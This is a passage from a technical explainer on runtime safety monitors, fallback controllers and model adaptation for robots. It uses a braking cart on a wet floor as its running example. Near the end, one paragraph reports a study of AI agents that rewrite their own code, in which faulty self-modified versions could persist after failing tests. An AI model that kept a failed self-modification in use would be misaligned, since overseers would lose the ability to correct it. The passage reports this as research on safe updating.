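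A chance constraint also doesn't distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If friction varies independently from one stop to the next (aleatoric), about 1 percent of stops overrun, and the chance of at least one overrun in a hundred stops is 63 percent. If friction is fixed but unknown (epistemic), there is a 1 percent chance that the floor is too slippery for the margin, in which case every stop from 2 m/s overruns. Otherwise none does. The margin is 0.42 metres in both cases.

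A designer who cares about the whole day can impose a joint chance constraint, which requires all the stops to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest way to meet it is to divide δ among the stops. If δ is 1 percent and is divided equally among a hundred stops, each stop may fail with probability 0.0001, and the clear distance rises to 0.49 metres.

### One margin for every model in the set

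The cart's belief about friction is a single model. If the designer has written down an uncertainty set 𝒰, the constraint can apply to every model in it:

Pr_P( h(u, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ for every P in 𝒰.

A robust chance constraint must hold even under the worst model considered possible. Suppose the mean friction may be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. The worst model has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts its lower 1 percent value at 0.38, and the cart then needs 0.53 metres to stop.

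The set can also allow any shape of distribution. If the designer trusts only the mean of 0.6 and the standard deviation of 0.05, Cantelli's inequality replaces z with √((1 − δ)/δ), which is 9.95 for δ = 0.01. The cart then plans for a friction of 0.10 and keeps 2.0 metres clear. The 0.42-metre margin was therefore short mostly because the designer assumed a bell curve. Two metres would be enough on the mopped floor too, but only by luck, because that floor's mean friction of 0.2 is outside this set as well.

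Between these extremes, an engineer can use data to determine the set. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to do this. The engineer draws samples, uses them to build a set of distributions that contains the true one with high confidence, and solves the control problem for the worst distribution in the set. As with interval models learned from data, the guarantee then involves two probabilities, the confidence that the set contains the true distribution and the probability that the constraints hold if it does.

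For the robust constraint to cover wet floors, the designer has to include them in the set, and the cart then keeps 1.02 metres clear even on dry days. *VLM-CASE* (2026) tries to avoid this extra clearance by adjusting the margin to the conditions. When its driving controller receives information that grip is low, it assumes weaker braking and widens the gap to the car ahead in advance. On wet roads, a basic predictive controller succeeded in only 50 percent of runs. Adjusting the margin works only if something recognises the slippery surface beforehand, so a wet floor that looks dry would get the dry margin.

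### Margins from recorded stops

Conformal prediction supplies a margin without assuming a bell curve or any other shape. The engineer records the residuals of K stops that played no part in fitting the model, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the new stop is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its residual exceeds the chosen value with probability at most δ, by the same ranking argument as in the conformal tests. The cart adds that value to its predicted stopping distance.

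The method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ recorded stops, which is 19 stops for a 95 percent guarantee and 99 stops for a 99 percent guarantee. With exactly 99 stops, the margin for the 99 percent guarantee is the largest recorded residual.

Lindemann and colleagues use such a margin in a controller. With a probability of at least 95 percent, their simulated robot has to pass within 0.6 of two locations measured only by noisy sensors. From K earlier readings with known true locations, they compute a bound C on the sensor error. The planner then treats the sensor readings as exact but tightens the tolerance from 0.6 to 0.6 − C. In 500 repetitions each with K = 100, 500 and 1,000, the bound held for 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 percent of new readings, respectively.

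Like the bound from the brake tests, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the margin from a particular set can fall short. With 99 recorded stops and a target of 99 percent, the chance that the resulting margin covers less than 99 percent of future stops is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 percent. If the engineer keeps using the largest residual as the margin, reducing that chance below 5 percent takes 299 stops. Lindemann and colleagues give general corrections of this kind, which provide confidence in the margin computed from a particular calibration set.

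A mopped floor breaks exchangeability, and the calculation then offers no protection. In a robust version, the engineer assumes that the new distribution of residuals lies within a distance ε of the recorded one and takes a higher-ranked residual to compensate. If the distance is total variation, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event, the required level rises from 1 − δ to roughly 1 − δ + ε. With δ = 0.01, a shift of half a percentage point requires the 99.5th percentile, and a shift of one percentage point or more makes the margin infinite. The correction therefore suits gradual drift but not a wet floor, where the distance is close to 1 if nearly every stop is longer than nearly every dry stop.

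### Handing over to a simpler controller

When no workable margin covers what may have happened, a system can replace its normal controller. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its standard form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the design as pairing a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable one. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region.

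For the cart, the capable controller could be a neural network that weaves through traffic, and the simple one could apply the brakes. With 15 checks a second, the monitor has to switch to braking as soon as the clear distance drops below about 0.55 metres, because the cart covers 13 centimetres before the next check. The argument holds however badly the network drives, provided that the monitor, the braking formula and the brakes are sound.

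That monitor tests the cart's position against a safety limit computed from the braking model, so it can't detect that the model itself has failed. A betting monitor or a residual check can, so a complete design needs one of them as well as the position monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) allows high-performance behaviour only while the safety conditions and the assumptions behind them both hold.

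Switching restricts the capable controller even when everything works. The capable controller has to stay inside the trusted controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which the trusted controller can provably bring the system back to safety, and engineers may be able to prove only a small region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) enlarges the usable region by giving a path-following robot several trusted controllers to choose from. The main alternative to switching is a safety filter, which adjusts each command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller, but it requires optimisation during operation and can make the commands chatter.

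### Fallback-safe model predictive control

A safe fallback is not always available, though many designs assume it is. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) do not make this assumption in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Their example is a delivery drone that uses a neural network to navigate from camera images. If the network fails, the drone could land, but this would be unsafe above a busy road.

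The method builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command, observes the result and plans again. Sinha and colleagues add a recovery set, which contains safe states where the robot can remain indefinitely by following a simple policy, using only sensors that keep working when the camera network fails. For example, a drone that has landed in a field with its motors off is in such a set.

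At every step the controller computes two plans, one for the task and one for recovery. Let R_k contain every state that the recovery plan could lead to after k steps, allowing for all disturbances within known bounds and all perception errors that count as normal. Let X be the safe states and X_R the recovery set. The controller accepts the pair of plans only if

R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T, R_{T+1} ⊆ X_R, and both plans begin with the same command.

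The shared first command keeps the recovery plan usable. If the controller plans at step t and an alarm comes at step t + 1, the robot has carried out only the command common to both plans, so it can continue with the recovery plan. If no alarm comes, the rest of that recovery plan, extended by the recovery policy, is still a valid recovery plan. A new pair of plans therefore exists at step t + 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every later step until an alarm.

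This argument requires the monitor to raise its alarm no later than the first step at which the perception error exceeds its normal bounds. No real monitor can promise that, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate one with recorded runs. Any score that tends to rise when perception fails will do. From each run that contains a fault, they keep only the score at the moment of the first fault. Successive images within a run depend on each other, but the runs don't, so conformal prediction applies to these scores. With n recorded faults, the chance that the monitor misses a fault is at most

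δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the conditions at the first fault in calibration and in deployment. TV is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the engineers recorded the calibration runs with the same controller, supervised by somebody or something that knew the true perception error. A useful monitor with a 95 percent guarantee needs at least 20 recorded faults.

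A poor score doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it causes more false alarms. The betting monitors instead limit false alarms but not how long detection takes. They can work without examples of failure, whereas this monitor needs examples of the kinds of failure it will encounter.

### What the experiments showed

Sinha and colleagues first simulated a drone whose vision fails partway through a landing, using a monitor that detects the failure perfectly. Their controller aborted the landing and flew the drone away, while a controller that always relied on vision crashed it. In another test, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe. Their controller slowed the drone and kept it within reach of the near side until it found a path from which the drone could reach the far side. With a controller that searched for a fallback only after the failure, the drone ended up on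 the strip.

The larger test simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. The aircraft used a vision network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. Rain, snow or darkness could degrade the images, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the system on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The rate of missed faults stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for risk limits as low as 5 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 percent of the runs that ended in a fallback would have failed without it.

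These are good results for perception failures, but the proof assumes the dynamics are known, apart from disturbances within fixed bounds. The proof covers rain's effect on the camera. If the same rain made the runway too slippery for those bounds, the recovery plan would be wrong even if the monitor raised its alarm on time. The framework also gives the aircraft no way to return to normal operation after a fallback.

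### Fallbacks prepared or planned on the spot

Later work has concentrated on which fallback to choose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes AESOP (Sinha et al., 2024), which uses language models to detect unfamiliar situations and select a response. AESOP's options are fixed in advance, whereas FORTRESS, introduced in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025), finds its own. During normal flight, a model that accepts images and text identifies possible landing sites, such as empty flat roofs, and language models list what could go wrong there. When a monitor raises an alarm, a fast planner computes a path that avoids the listed hazards and ends at one of the stored sites.

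The preparation matters because it completes the slower steps before the alarm. On a physical drone, finding landing sites took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing hazards took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, each hazard check took about 0.01 seconds, and path planning took 1.28 seconds.

A hovering drone can wait 1.28 seconds, but a cart moving at 2 m/s would travel more than 2.5 metres in that time. Some robots have even less time to respond. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking robot to a balancing policy when a fall looks unavoidable. The monitor predicted every fall, but under the most severe disturbances the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction.

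FORTRESS also gives up a central feature of the 2023 method, a recovery plan that is ready when the alarm comes. If the planner can't find a safe path to one site, it has to try another. Like the 2023 method, FORTRESS assumes known dynamics, and Ganai and colleagues list varying surface friction as one of the topics for future work. The automated driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each recovery path before the car follows it. If no path passes, the car brakes conservatively, without the assurance of a checked path.

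### The fallback has a model too

Emergency braking only requires the cart to apply its brakes, but the claim that this is safe still depends on a model of friction, and the friction has just changed.

| Friction | Distance needed from 2 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 0.42 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.34 m | 2.2 m/s |
| 0.48 | 0.42 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.3 | 0.68 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.2 | 1.02 m | 1.3 m/s |
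| 0.1 | 2.04 m | 0.9 m/s |

On the mopped floor, the cart can stop within 0.42 metres only if it is travelling at about 1.3 m/s or less. Even a perfect monitor that raised its alarm at the edge of the puddle would not change this. For the fallback to work on wet floors, the cart must therefore leave more room before every crossing or drive about a third slower, even on dry floors, and the designer has to make this choice before any alarm. In practice the alarm is also late, because a residual appears only after the cart has braked, so the cart makes its first stop on the wet floor with the dry-floor margin whatever the monitor does.

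*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a braking fallback fails. In the simulation, a car travelling at 10 m/s reached a patch of black ice with one or two obstacles on it. Friction was 0.25 on the ice and 1.0 elsewhere, so by the simple stopping-distance formula the car needs about 20 metres to stop on the ice, compared with about 5 on the rest of the road. The car's friction estimate became correct only once the car was on the ice. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision or left the controller with no permitted command, as a range across four safety filters.

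| Available fallback | Failures |
|---|---|
| Brake hard | 62–78% |
| Change lane to the left | 30–76% |
| Change lane to the right | 14–82% |
| All of these, plus the normal controller (Kim and colleagues' method) | 0% |

The method simulates every fallback for the next three seconds and discards those that would hit something or leave no permitted command. It then picks the fallback that leaves the widest choice of commands and changes the normal command only as much as necessary. A version with the same fallbacks but a different choice rule, which always preferred the smallest immediate change, failed in 34 percent of trials, apparently because it delayed evasive action too long.

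The ice experiment is strong evidence against relying on a single fallback, but the method still predicts every manoeuvre with the current friction estimate. If that estimate were 0.6 on a floor where friction was 0.2, all the simulated escapes would be wrong. The method also predicts safety only three seconds ahead. To guarantee safety after that, the library has to contain fallbacks that provably end in a state the robot can hold safely.

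The problem also affects drones. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone about 59 percent heavier than its model assumed. Its safety filter let it continue as long as a predicted escape manoeuvre stayed within the limits. The prediction used the wrong mass, so the filter intervened too late and the drone fell below its minimum altitude. A version of the filter that allowed for possible parameter errors, and reduced the allowance as it learned, kept the drone safe. It required known bounds on each parameter and an escape manoeuvre that works for every value within them. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that the unmodified method can't assure safety when the model is uncertain.

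Sometimes no manoeuvre can prevent a collision, and a fallback can only reduce the damage. In the simulations in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a car one second from a collision could not avoid it at any tested speed when the friction coefficient was below 0.3.

### When stopping is the wrong response

A cautious manoeuvre can also do harm when it works as designed. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, stated that the taxi travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator,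 the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was.

Standing still can be dangerous too. Kim and colleagues simulated a delivery robot in hospital corridors, where stretchers that filled the usable width approached at 3.0 m/s. The robot's top speed was 2.85 m/s, so it could neither pass them nor outrun them indefinitely, and stopping left it in their way. With a library of fallbacks that included entering a nearby room, the robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 cases. With the best single-fallback filter, which had the robot retrace its route, it reached its goal in 14.

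Both examples are reasons not to assume that a stopped robot is safe. *Physical AI* warns that reaching a safe state doesn't mean the robot can finish its task, and that one shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can disable both the monitor and the fallback. A list of what the fallback depends on would help an assessor. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) asks designers to report the states in which the system can stop, the control it has left, the longest delay before it acts, and the sensors it needs. For the cart, the list would also have to include the lowest friction at which its brakes can still stop it in time.

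The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaces a command with slower, more careful driving if it predicts that the command would make the vehicle unsafe or the mission unachievable. For a cart on a wet floor, driving slowly has another advantage over standing still, because a stationary cart makes no new stops from which to learn how the floor now grips.

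## Adapting the model and restoring the guarantee

A cart that keeps driving slowly on the wet floor collects data from new stops, and it could use that data to refit its braking model. The alarm alone isn't enough to decide whether it should. The alarm may be false, a sensor may be faulty, or the floor may be dry again within the hour. In each case the old model is worth keeping, and replacing it takes a lot of new data. The robot on the line of cells needed 7,458 moves to learn its uncertainty set, and if it discarded the set after a false alarm, it would need as many again to relearn it.

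If the rules have changed permanently, the robot has to update its model, but the update doesn't restore its guarantee, even if the refitted model predicts far better than the old one. The proof that the robot reaches the charger with a probability of at least 84 percent covers only the processes in the old set.

### Weakening old evidence after a change

Ordinary refitting is slow because old data outvote new data. Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE*, describe a method that weakens the old data when a change looks likely. Their model predicts the next state as

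x′ = f(x, u) + θ·z + noise,

where f is a standard physics model, x is the state and u is the command. A neural network called the encoder turns x and u into a short list of features z. The researchers train the encoder before deployment and then freeze it, so the robot adjusts only the weights θ. It does so by Bayesian linear regression, which keeps a best estimate of each weight along with its uncertainty, and updates both exactly after every observation.

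At each step the program considers two possibilities. If nothing has changed, it updates θ as usual. If the world has changed, it first multiplies the precision of its belief about θ (the inverse of the variance) by β², where β is between 0 and 1. This leaves the best estimate of θ unchanged but gives it less weight in the update.

Suppose a cart's only weight is its average stopping distance, 1,000 dry stops average 2.0 metres, and β is 0.1. After a declared change, those 1,000 stops count as ten. Ten wet stops of 3.2 metres then move the estimate to 2.6 metres, and forty move it to 2.96. Without the weakening, forty would move it only to 2.05 metres. If the declaration is false, the estimate for the dry floor becomes as uncertain as if it came from only ten stops.

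The probability of a change comes from Bayes' rule:

Pr(change) = πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π).

Here π is the probability of a change before the latest residual is known, and Λ is the likelihood of that residual under the weakened belief divided by its likelihood under the ordinary one. Suppose π is 1 percent and stopping distances have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A stop 15 centimetres too long raises the probability of a change to only 1.4 percent. A stop 50 centimetres too long raises it to 46 percent, and the 1.2 metres on the mopped floor makes a change practically certain.

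One strange reading could still be noise, so the program keeps a short list of competing histories, such as "no change so far" and "one change, at step 40", each with its own estimate of θ. At each step, every history splits in two, and the program keeps the best-scoring ones and predicts with their weighted average. If later readings look normal, the history without a change can score highest again.

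The published scoring rule reacts more strongly to each residual than this suggests. The derivation requires the probability of a change before the latest residual is known, but the algorithm uses the probability afterwards, so it counts each residual twice. For the stop that was 50 centimetres too long, the score would favour a change by 74 to 1, whereas Bayes' rule gives slightly less than even odds.

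### A lighter pole and a dropped payload

Yadav and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole by moving back and forth. In ten runs of 120 steps, they pushed the cart and made both the cart and the pole 10 percent lighter at steps 0, 40 and 80. The table gives the prediction error summed over a run.

| Method | Summed error |
|---|---|
| ARCADE | 5.83 |
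| ARCADE without change detection | 10.28 |
| Gaussian process | 12.53 |
| Neural network that updates its last layer | 17.76 |
| ARCADE's model from before deployment, never updated | 24.03 |

They then flew a physical drone in a figure of eight with a payload swinging from a cable, and released the payload just before the second lap. They ran ten trials for each combination of three payloads and three speeds. These are the average tracking errors for the easiest and hardest combinations.

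| Method | 75 g at 0.5 m/s | 175 g at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 8.6 cm | 26.9 cm |
| Neural network that updates its last layer | 7.7 cm | 17.8 cm |
| ARCADE without change detection | 6.5 cm | 13.5 cm |
| ARCADE | 5.4 cm | 12.0 cm |

Change detection accounts for about a third of the improvement over the fixed model in the easy case and a tenth in the hard one. These averages cover the whole flight, but the benefit should be concentrated just after the payload is released. During that period, the robot recovered its height fastest with the full method, while the version without change detection kept using weights learned with the payload attached.

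The test was also easy for the frozen encoder. Its training flights carried payloads of 10, 100 and 200 grams, so a drone that drops its payload is only just outside the conditions it was trained on. Adapting to a damaged rotor might require features that the encoder never learned to produce.

### What the ARCADE proofs cover

Yadav and colleagues prove three results about prediction. If the world stays fixed, some θ describes it exactly, and the robot's motion keeps exercising every feature, the estimate converges to that θ. If the number of changes is limited, the variance of the predictions stays bounded. And over T steps with κ changes and ℓ features, the total squared error exceeds that of the best sequence of weights chosen in hindsight by at most an amount of order

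log T + κ·ℓ·log T.

This last result is a bound on regret, the price of not having known when the changes would come.

The proofs rest on conditions that the program doesn't enforce. The regret bound assumes that the true history of changes always stays on the short list. The variance bound assumes that a weakened belief is never vaguer than the one the robot started with. If recent motion hasn't exercised some feature, each declared change with β = 0.1 multiplies the variance of that feature's weight by 100, so a few false declarations could break the second assumption. The paper mentions restoring the original belief at each change as a remedy.

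Even under ideal conditions, none of these results guarantees that a robot will stay within its safety limits while it relearns. A regret bound limits only a total across all stops. Overshooting one stop by 1.2 metres adds 1.44 to the total squared error, which is negligible over 10,000 stops but may put the cart in the crossing. The bound also compares the robot only with the best weights for the same frozen features. If those features leave out what changed, even the best weights predict badly, so the regret can be small while every prediction is poor.

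The drone's controller doesn't fill this gap. It multiplies the penalty for straying from the planned path by a factor that grows with the model's uncertainty. This makes the drone correct deviations more strongly, but it adds no margin to the safety limits, which the controller checks only along the single path the model predicts.

Other work shows that the gap matters in practice. *Neural Barriers* (2026) compared several safety controllers and found that an earlier adaptive design violated its limits when the dynamics changed drastically, because its learned correction was not accurate enough. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a controller that updates its model when prediction errors jump, and reports that the controller preserved predictive safety when the simulated dynamics switched abruptly at step 300. A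 safety prediction made just after such a switch can be no more reliable than the controller's assumptions about the new dynamics, which is a reason to state those assumptions and prove them sufficient in advance.

### Candidate models that carry their own proofs

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), engineers prepare a set of candidate models before deployment. Each model contains equations for the physical world, a rule for which actions are allowed, and a computer-checked proof that the rule ensures safety if the world follows those equations.

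Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates with verification-preserving model updates, which take a model and its proof and return a changed model with its own proof. One update adds a disturbance to the equations, tightens the controller's rule to allow for it, and edits the proof to match. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the results. This takes too much computing to do while a robot is moving, so most of it happens at design time.

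During operation, the robot repeatedly removes every candidate that the latest observation contradicts, then chooses among the actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates. Suppose the cart's candidates are floors with friction coefficients of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. From 2 m/s, the cart would need 0.34, 0.68 and 1.02 metres to stop on these floors, so it begins by keeping 1.02 metres clear. If its first stop takes 0.34 metres, only the 0.6 candidate remains, and the cart can keep a much shorter distance clear.

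The robot provably stays safe at every step, even while it doesn't know which candidate model is right. Observations never contradict the true model, so the robot never removes it, and every action the robot takes is safe under all remaining candidates. An active version of the algorithm also favours actions that will rule out a candidate, much like a probe, but it only chooses among actions that are safe under every remaining candidate.

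In a simulated cruise-control task, the car's acceleration was off by an unknown factor that stayed constant within each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method caused no crashes, while the researchers' earlier method, which relied on a single model, caused 204. The researchers translated the checks into Python by hand and replaced continuous time with discrete steps, so the experiment illustrates the theorem, but the proof does not fully apply to the code they ran.

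### When no candidate is true

The theorem assumes that the set contains an accurate model at the start. Spilled oil with a friction coefficient of 0.1 would break this assumption. The cart would need 2.04 metres to stop, but every candidate model would treat 1.02 metres of clearance as enough. Observing the first overrun would rule out all three candidates and leave the set empty. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining candidate. With none remaining, it allows every action, including driving into the crossing at full speed.

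The theorem does not cover this case, but the fix is easy. An implementation should treat an empty set as proof of model mismatch and switch to the fallback, similar to the shutdown that Daniels and colleagues call for.

A change during operation can empty the set even when the list includes the right model. Suppose the cart has removed the low-friction candidates after a dry stop, and somebody then mops the floor. The true friction is now 0.2, but that candidate is gone. The cart has to put the removed candidates back, and it can do so safely only from a state that is acceptable under all of them. A cart standing still at a safe distance from the crossing is in such a state, but one travelling at 2 m/s with 0.34 metres of clear floor is not.

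Fulton and Platzer use such a restart in a different setting. In one experiment, a car had to pass through an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian. The car restored all its candidates between the two tasks, which is valid because the second task can start safely from any state in which the first can end.

The later paper *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Platzer also co-wrote, replaces the list of candidates with adjustable bounds. In one example, a train's brakes respond to commands with unknown strength. A single proof shows that the train stops in time for any valid bounds on that strength. As measurements accumulate, the bounds tighten and the train can brake later without a new proof.

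The bounds come from noisy measurements, so each one has a small chance of being wrong. The designer limits the total chance of failure, typically to about one in a million, and every new bound uses up part of that limit. Suppose the measured acceleration has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². A bound with a one-in-a-million chance of failure needs a margin of 0.95 m/s² if it uses one reading, or 0.19 m/s² if it uses the average of 25. The system has to choose which readings to combine before it knows their values, because otherwise it could keep only the favorable ones.

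Feng and colleagues prove that the train stays safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget if the environment fits the assumptions. One assumption is that the unknown quantities stay constant throughout a run, and the bounds only ever tighten. If the train's brakes weakened halfway through a run, it would be using a bound that is no longer true. Starting a new run with the original wide bounds and a fresh budget restores the guarantee, as long as the brakes' reduced strength is still within those bounds.

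*LBA-CBF* (2026) handles abrupt changes by ignoring old observations. Its safety filter ranks candidate models by their recent prediction errors, keeps those within a tolerance of the best, and allows only actions that are safe under all of them. After a fixed number of new observations, those from before the change no longer affect the ranking, so a model rejected on a dry floor can be readmitted on a wet one. Because the tolerance is relative to the best candidate, at least one model always remains. The filter can therefore keep running, but it raises no alarm when all the candidates are wrong. A separate limit on the best candidate's error would provide one.

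### Learning a skill from a person

A robot may also be unable to continue because nobody has taught it what to do. Technische Universität München's 23 November announcement, *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), describes a robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for a person to demonstrate the task. It stores each new skill in an adapter, a small addition to its neural network. Two papers from the same research group each match one part of this description.

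*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure a robot's uncertainty. The policies it studies produce a movement by starting from random noise and shifting it in small steps towards a plausible sequence of actions. The researchers train two copies of a policy and add up the squared differences between the two copies' shifts. This is ensemble disagreement applied to actions, so it measures epistemic uncertainty about what to do.

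As a failure detector, the score reached a balanced accuracy of 72 percent across simulated and physical tasks, 8 percentage points above the next best method. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. The detector left 81 percent of successful runs unflagged, which implies that it caught about 63 percent of failures. A robot that "simply stops" when unsure would therefore not stop in more than a third of the runs that fail.

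The researchers also use this score to choose which demonstrations to collect. With 150 demonstrations across three physical tasks, including stacking bowls and putting a Lego brick in a drawer, this method achieved an average success rate of 47 percent, compared with 39 percent for the best alternative. The other methods either needed at least 30 more demonstrations to match these results or did not match them. Thirty is 20 percent of 150, which may explain the announcement's figure of up to 20 percent less training.

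When a network trains on a new task, it usually gets worse at the old ones because the same weights serve both. To address this forgetting, *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) freezes the existing network and trains a new adapter. With each adapter, it trains a small network to reconstruct the internal features typical of that task. During operation, the robot activates the adapter whose companion network best reconstructs the current features.

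The researchers taught a robot arm five tasks in sequence and tested it ten times on each task after every stage. Forgetting is the average drop in success rate, in percentage points, after the robot learns other tasks.

| Method | Success on a task just learned | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole network | 68% | 80.0 |
| Mix old demonstrations with new ones | 60% | 17.1 |
| CLARE | 62% | −2.9 |

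The negative value means that the robot later did slightly better on old tasks, but with only ten tests per task, the difference from zero could easily be due to chance. In simulation, CLARE learned 40 tasks in sequence and retained them, whereas mixing in old demonstrations led to a forgetting score of 23. Each task increased memory use by about 2 percent. Training took about five hours per physical task, so this kind of adaptation happens between shifts, not during a stop.

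The published experiments tested the two halves separately. In the uncertainty study, the robot used no adapters and avoided forgetting by mixing old data into its training. Neither half addresses structural change. CLARE chooses an adapter based on how the network represents the situation, so a wet floor that looks dry would activate the adapter for a dry floor. It always chooses the closest match, even if no stored skill fits. After training, around 60 percent of attempts succeed, with no proof of what happens in the rest.

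### Detecting the wind and relearning the line

On Kurečka and colleagues' windy line, the best monitor needs about 59 rightward moves to detect the wind. Relearning the success rate of one of those moves to within 0.1 takes about 185 trials, by the same Hoeffding formula as before. Relearning all 22 probabilities takes 7,458 moves, about 126 times as many as detecting the wind.

Detection is quicker because it only requires evidence that the set is wrong somewhere, and moves in every cell add to that evidence. A proof about a whole trip needs a bound for every move the trip might involve. Detection can take longer than the proof when the change is small, such as the drop in the success rate to 0.64, which takes about 13,700 moves to detect.

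After the alarm, the robot can no longer rely on its old guarantee and doesn't yet have a new one. The moves that led to the alarm are poor data for building one, because some may date from before the change and because the monitor stopped when the results looked unusual, which biases an ordinary estimate. Counting only moves made after the alarm avoids both problems.

A new guarantee may also be much weaker than the old one. Suppose the robot assumes the wind is the same in every cell, pools all its leftward moves to estimate one probability of success, and observes a success rate of 0.55. The table shows the results of the earlier formula for the trip to the charger, using a 95 percent confidence interval.

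| Leftward moves since the alarm | Interval for the success rate | Guaranteed chance of reaching the charger |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 8% |
| 738 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 25% |
| 18,445 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 45% |

The true chance is 50 percent, so no amount of relearning will meet a site's requirement of 80 percent. Even with an accurate model and a valid proof, the robot would not be allowed to make the trip. It needs a different task, such as a trip to the right, or somebody has to deal with the wind.

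Relearning suits lasting changes. A cart that brakes 300 times a day, around the clock, needs about 15 hours to make 185 stops. A mopped floor dries before then, so the later, dry stops would spoil the cart's estimate for wet floors, and the estimate would come too late to use. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) points out that adaptive controllers typically have to relearn even conditions they have met before, because they don't remember them. If cleaners mop the aisle every evening, it is better to prepare a wet-floor model and its proof once, store both, and restore them when the evidence indicates that the floor is wet.

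### What to rebuild before normal operation resumes

Before the cart returns to normal speed, an engineer has to replace everything that depended on the old floor, not just the braking model.

| What the cart relies on | Why the old version fails | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking distance | It assumes the old friction. | A distance that covers the lowest friction now considered possible |
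| Uncertainty set | The true process lies outside it. | A set built from data collected after the change |
| Safety proof | It covers only the old set. | A new verification of every task the cart will perform |
| Margin from recorded stops | New stops are not exchangeable with the recorded ones. | At least 99 new stops for a 99 percent margin |
| Monitors | They compare new data with the old set and the old stops. | Monitors for the new set, with new reference data |

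The braking distance comes first because the cart needs a working fallback while it collects the rest of the data. The data for the margin should be separate from the data used to refit the model, since a model's residuals are usually smaller on the stops it was fitted to.

Restarting the monitor after every update adds to the risk of false alarms, just as daily resets do. An engineer can give the first model a false-alarm limit of 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and so on, halving it each time, so that the total stays below 5 percent for any number of updates. For the rightward wind, each halving delays detection by only about 14 moves.

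*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) examines Simplex-style designs, which are meant to let engineers retrain or replace the unverified controller without repeating the safety argument, because the argument concerns only the gate that checks the controller's actions. According to the paper, a widely used way of certifying such systems undermines this benefit. Even where engineers can replace the controller this way, that doesn't help a cart on a changed floor, because the gate itself uses the braking model.

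A proof also can't cover anything missing from its model, so tests have to supplement it. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends isolating new data before training on them, testing each proposed update on a frozen set of scenarios, and deploying it gradually, with an earlier version saved to return to. If warning signs increase, operators should stop the learning, restore the earlier version, restrict where the robot may work, or call for human review. After a structural change, such as a dry floor becoming wet, a correct new model will fail the frozen scenarios that record how the dry floor behaved, so an engineer has to decide which scenarios still describe the world.

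The system also needs a rule for when every proposed update fails its tests. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studied this with AI agents that rewrite their own code. If the system kept its current version whenever all the candidates failed, a faulty version could stay in use even though the tests had exposed it. Returning to the original version restored correct behaviour, because the requirements had not changed and the original still met them. A cart's original braking model can't be relied on when the floor has changed, so the cart should return to its fallback instead.

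### How learning can erase the evidence of a fault

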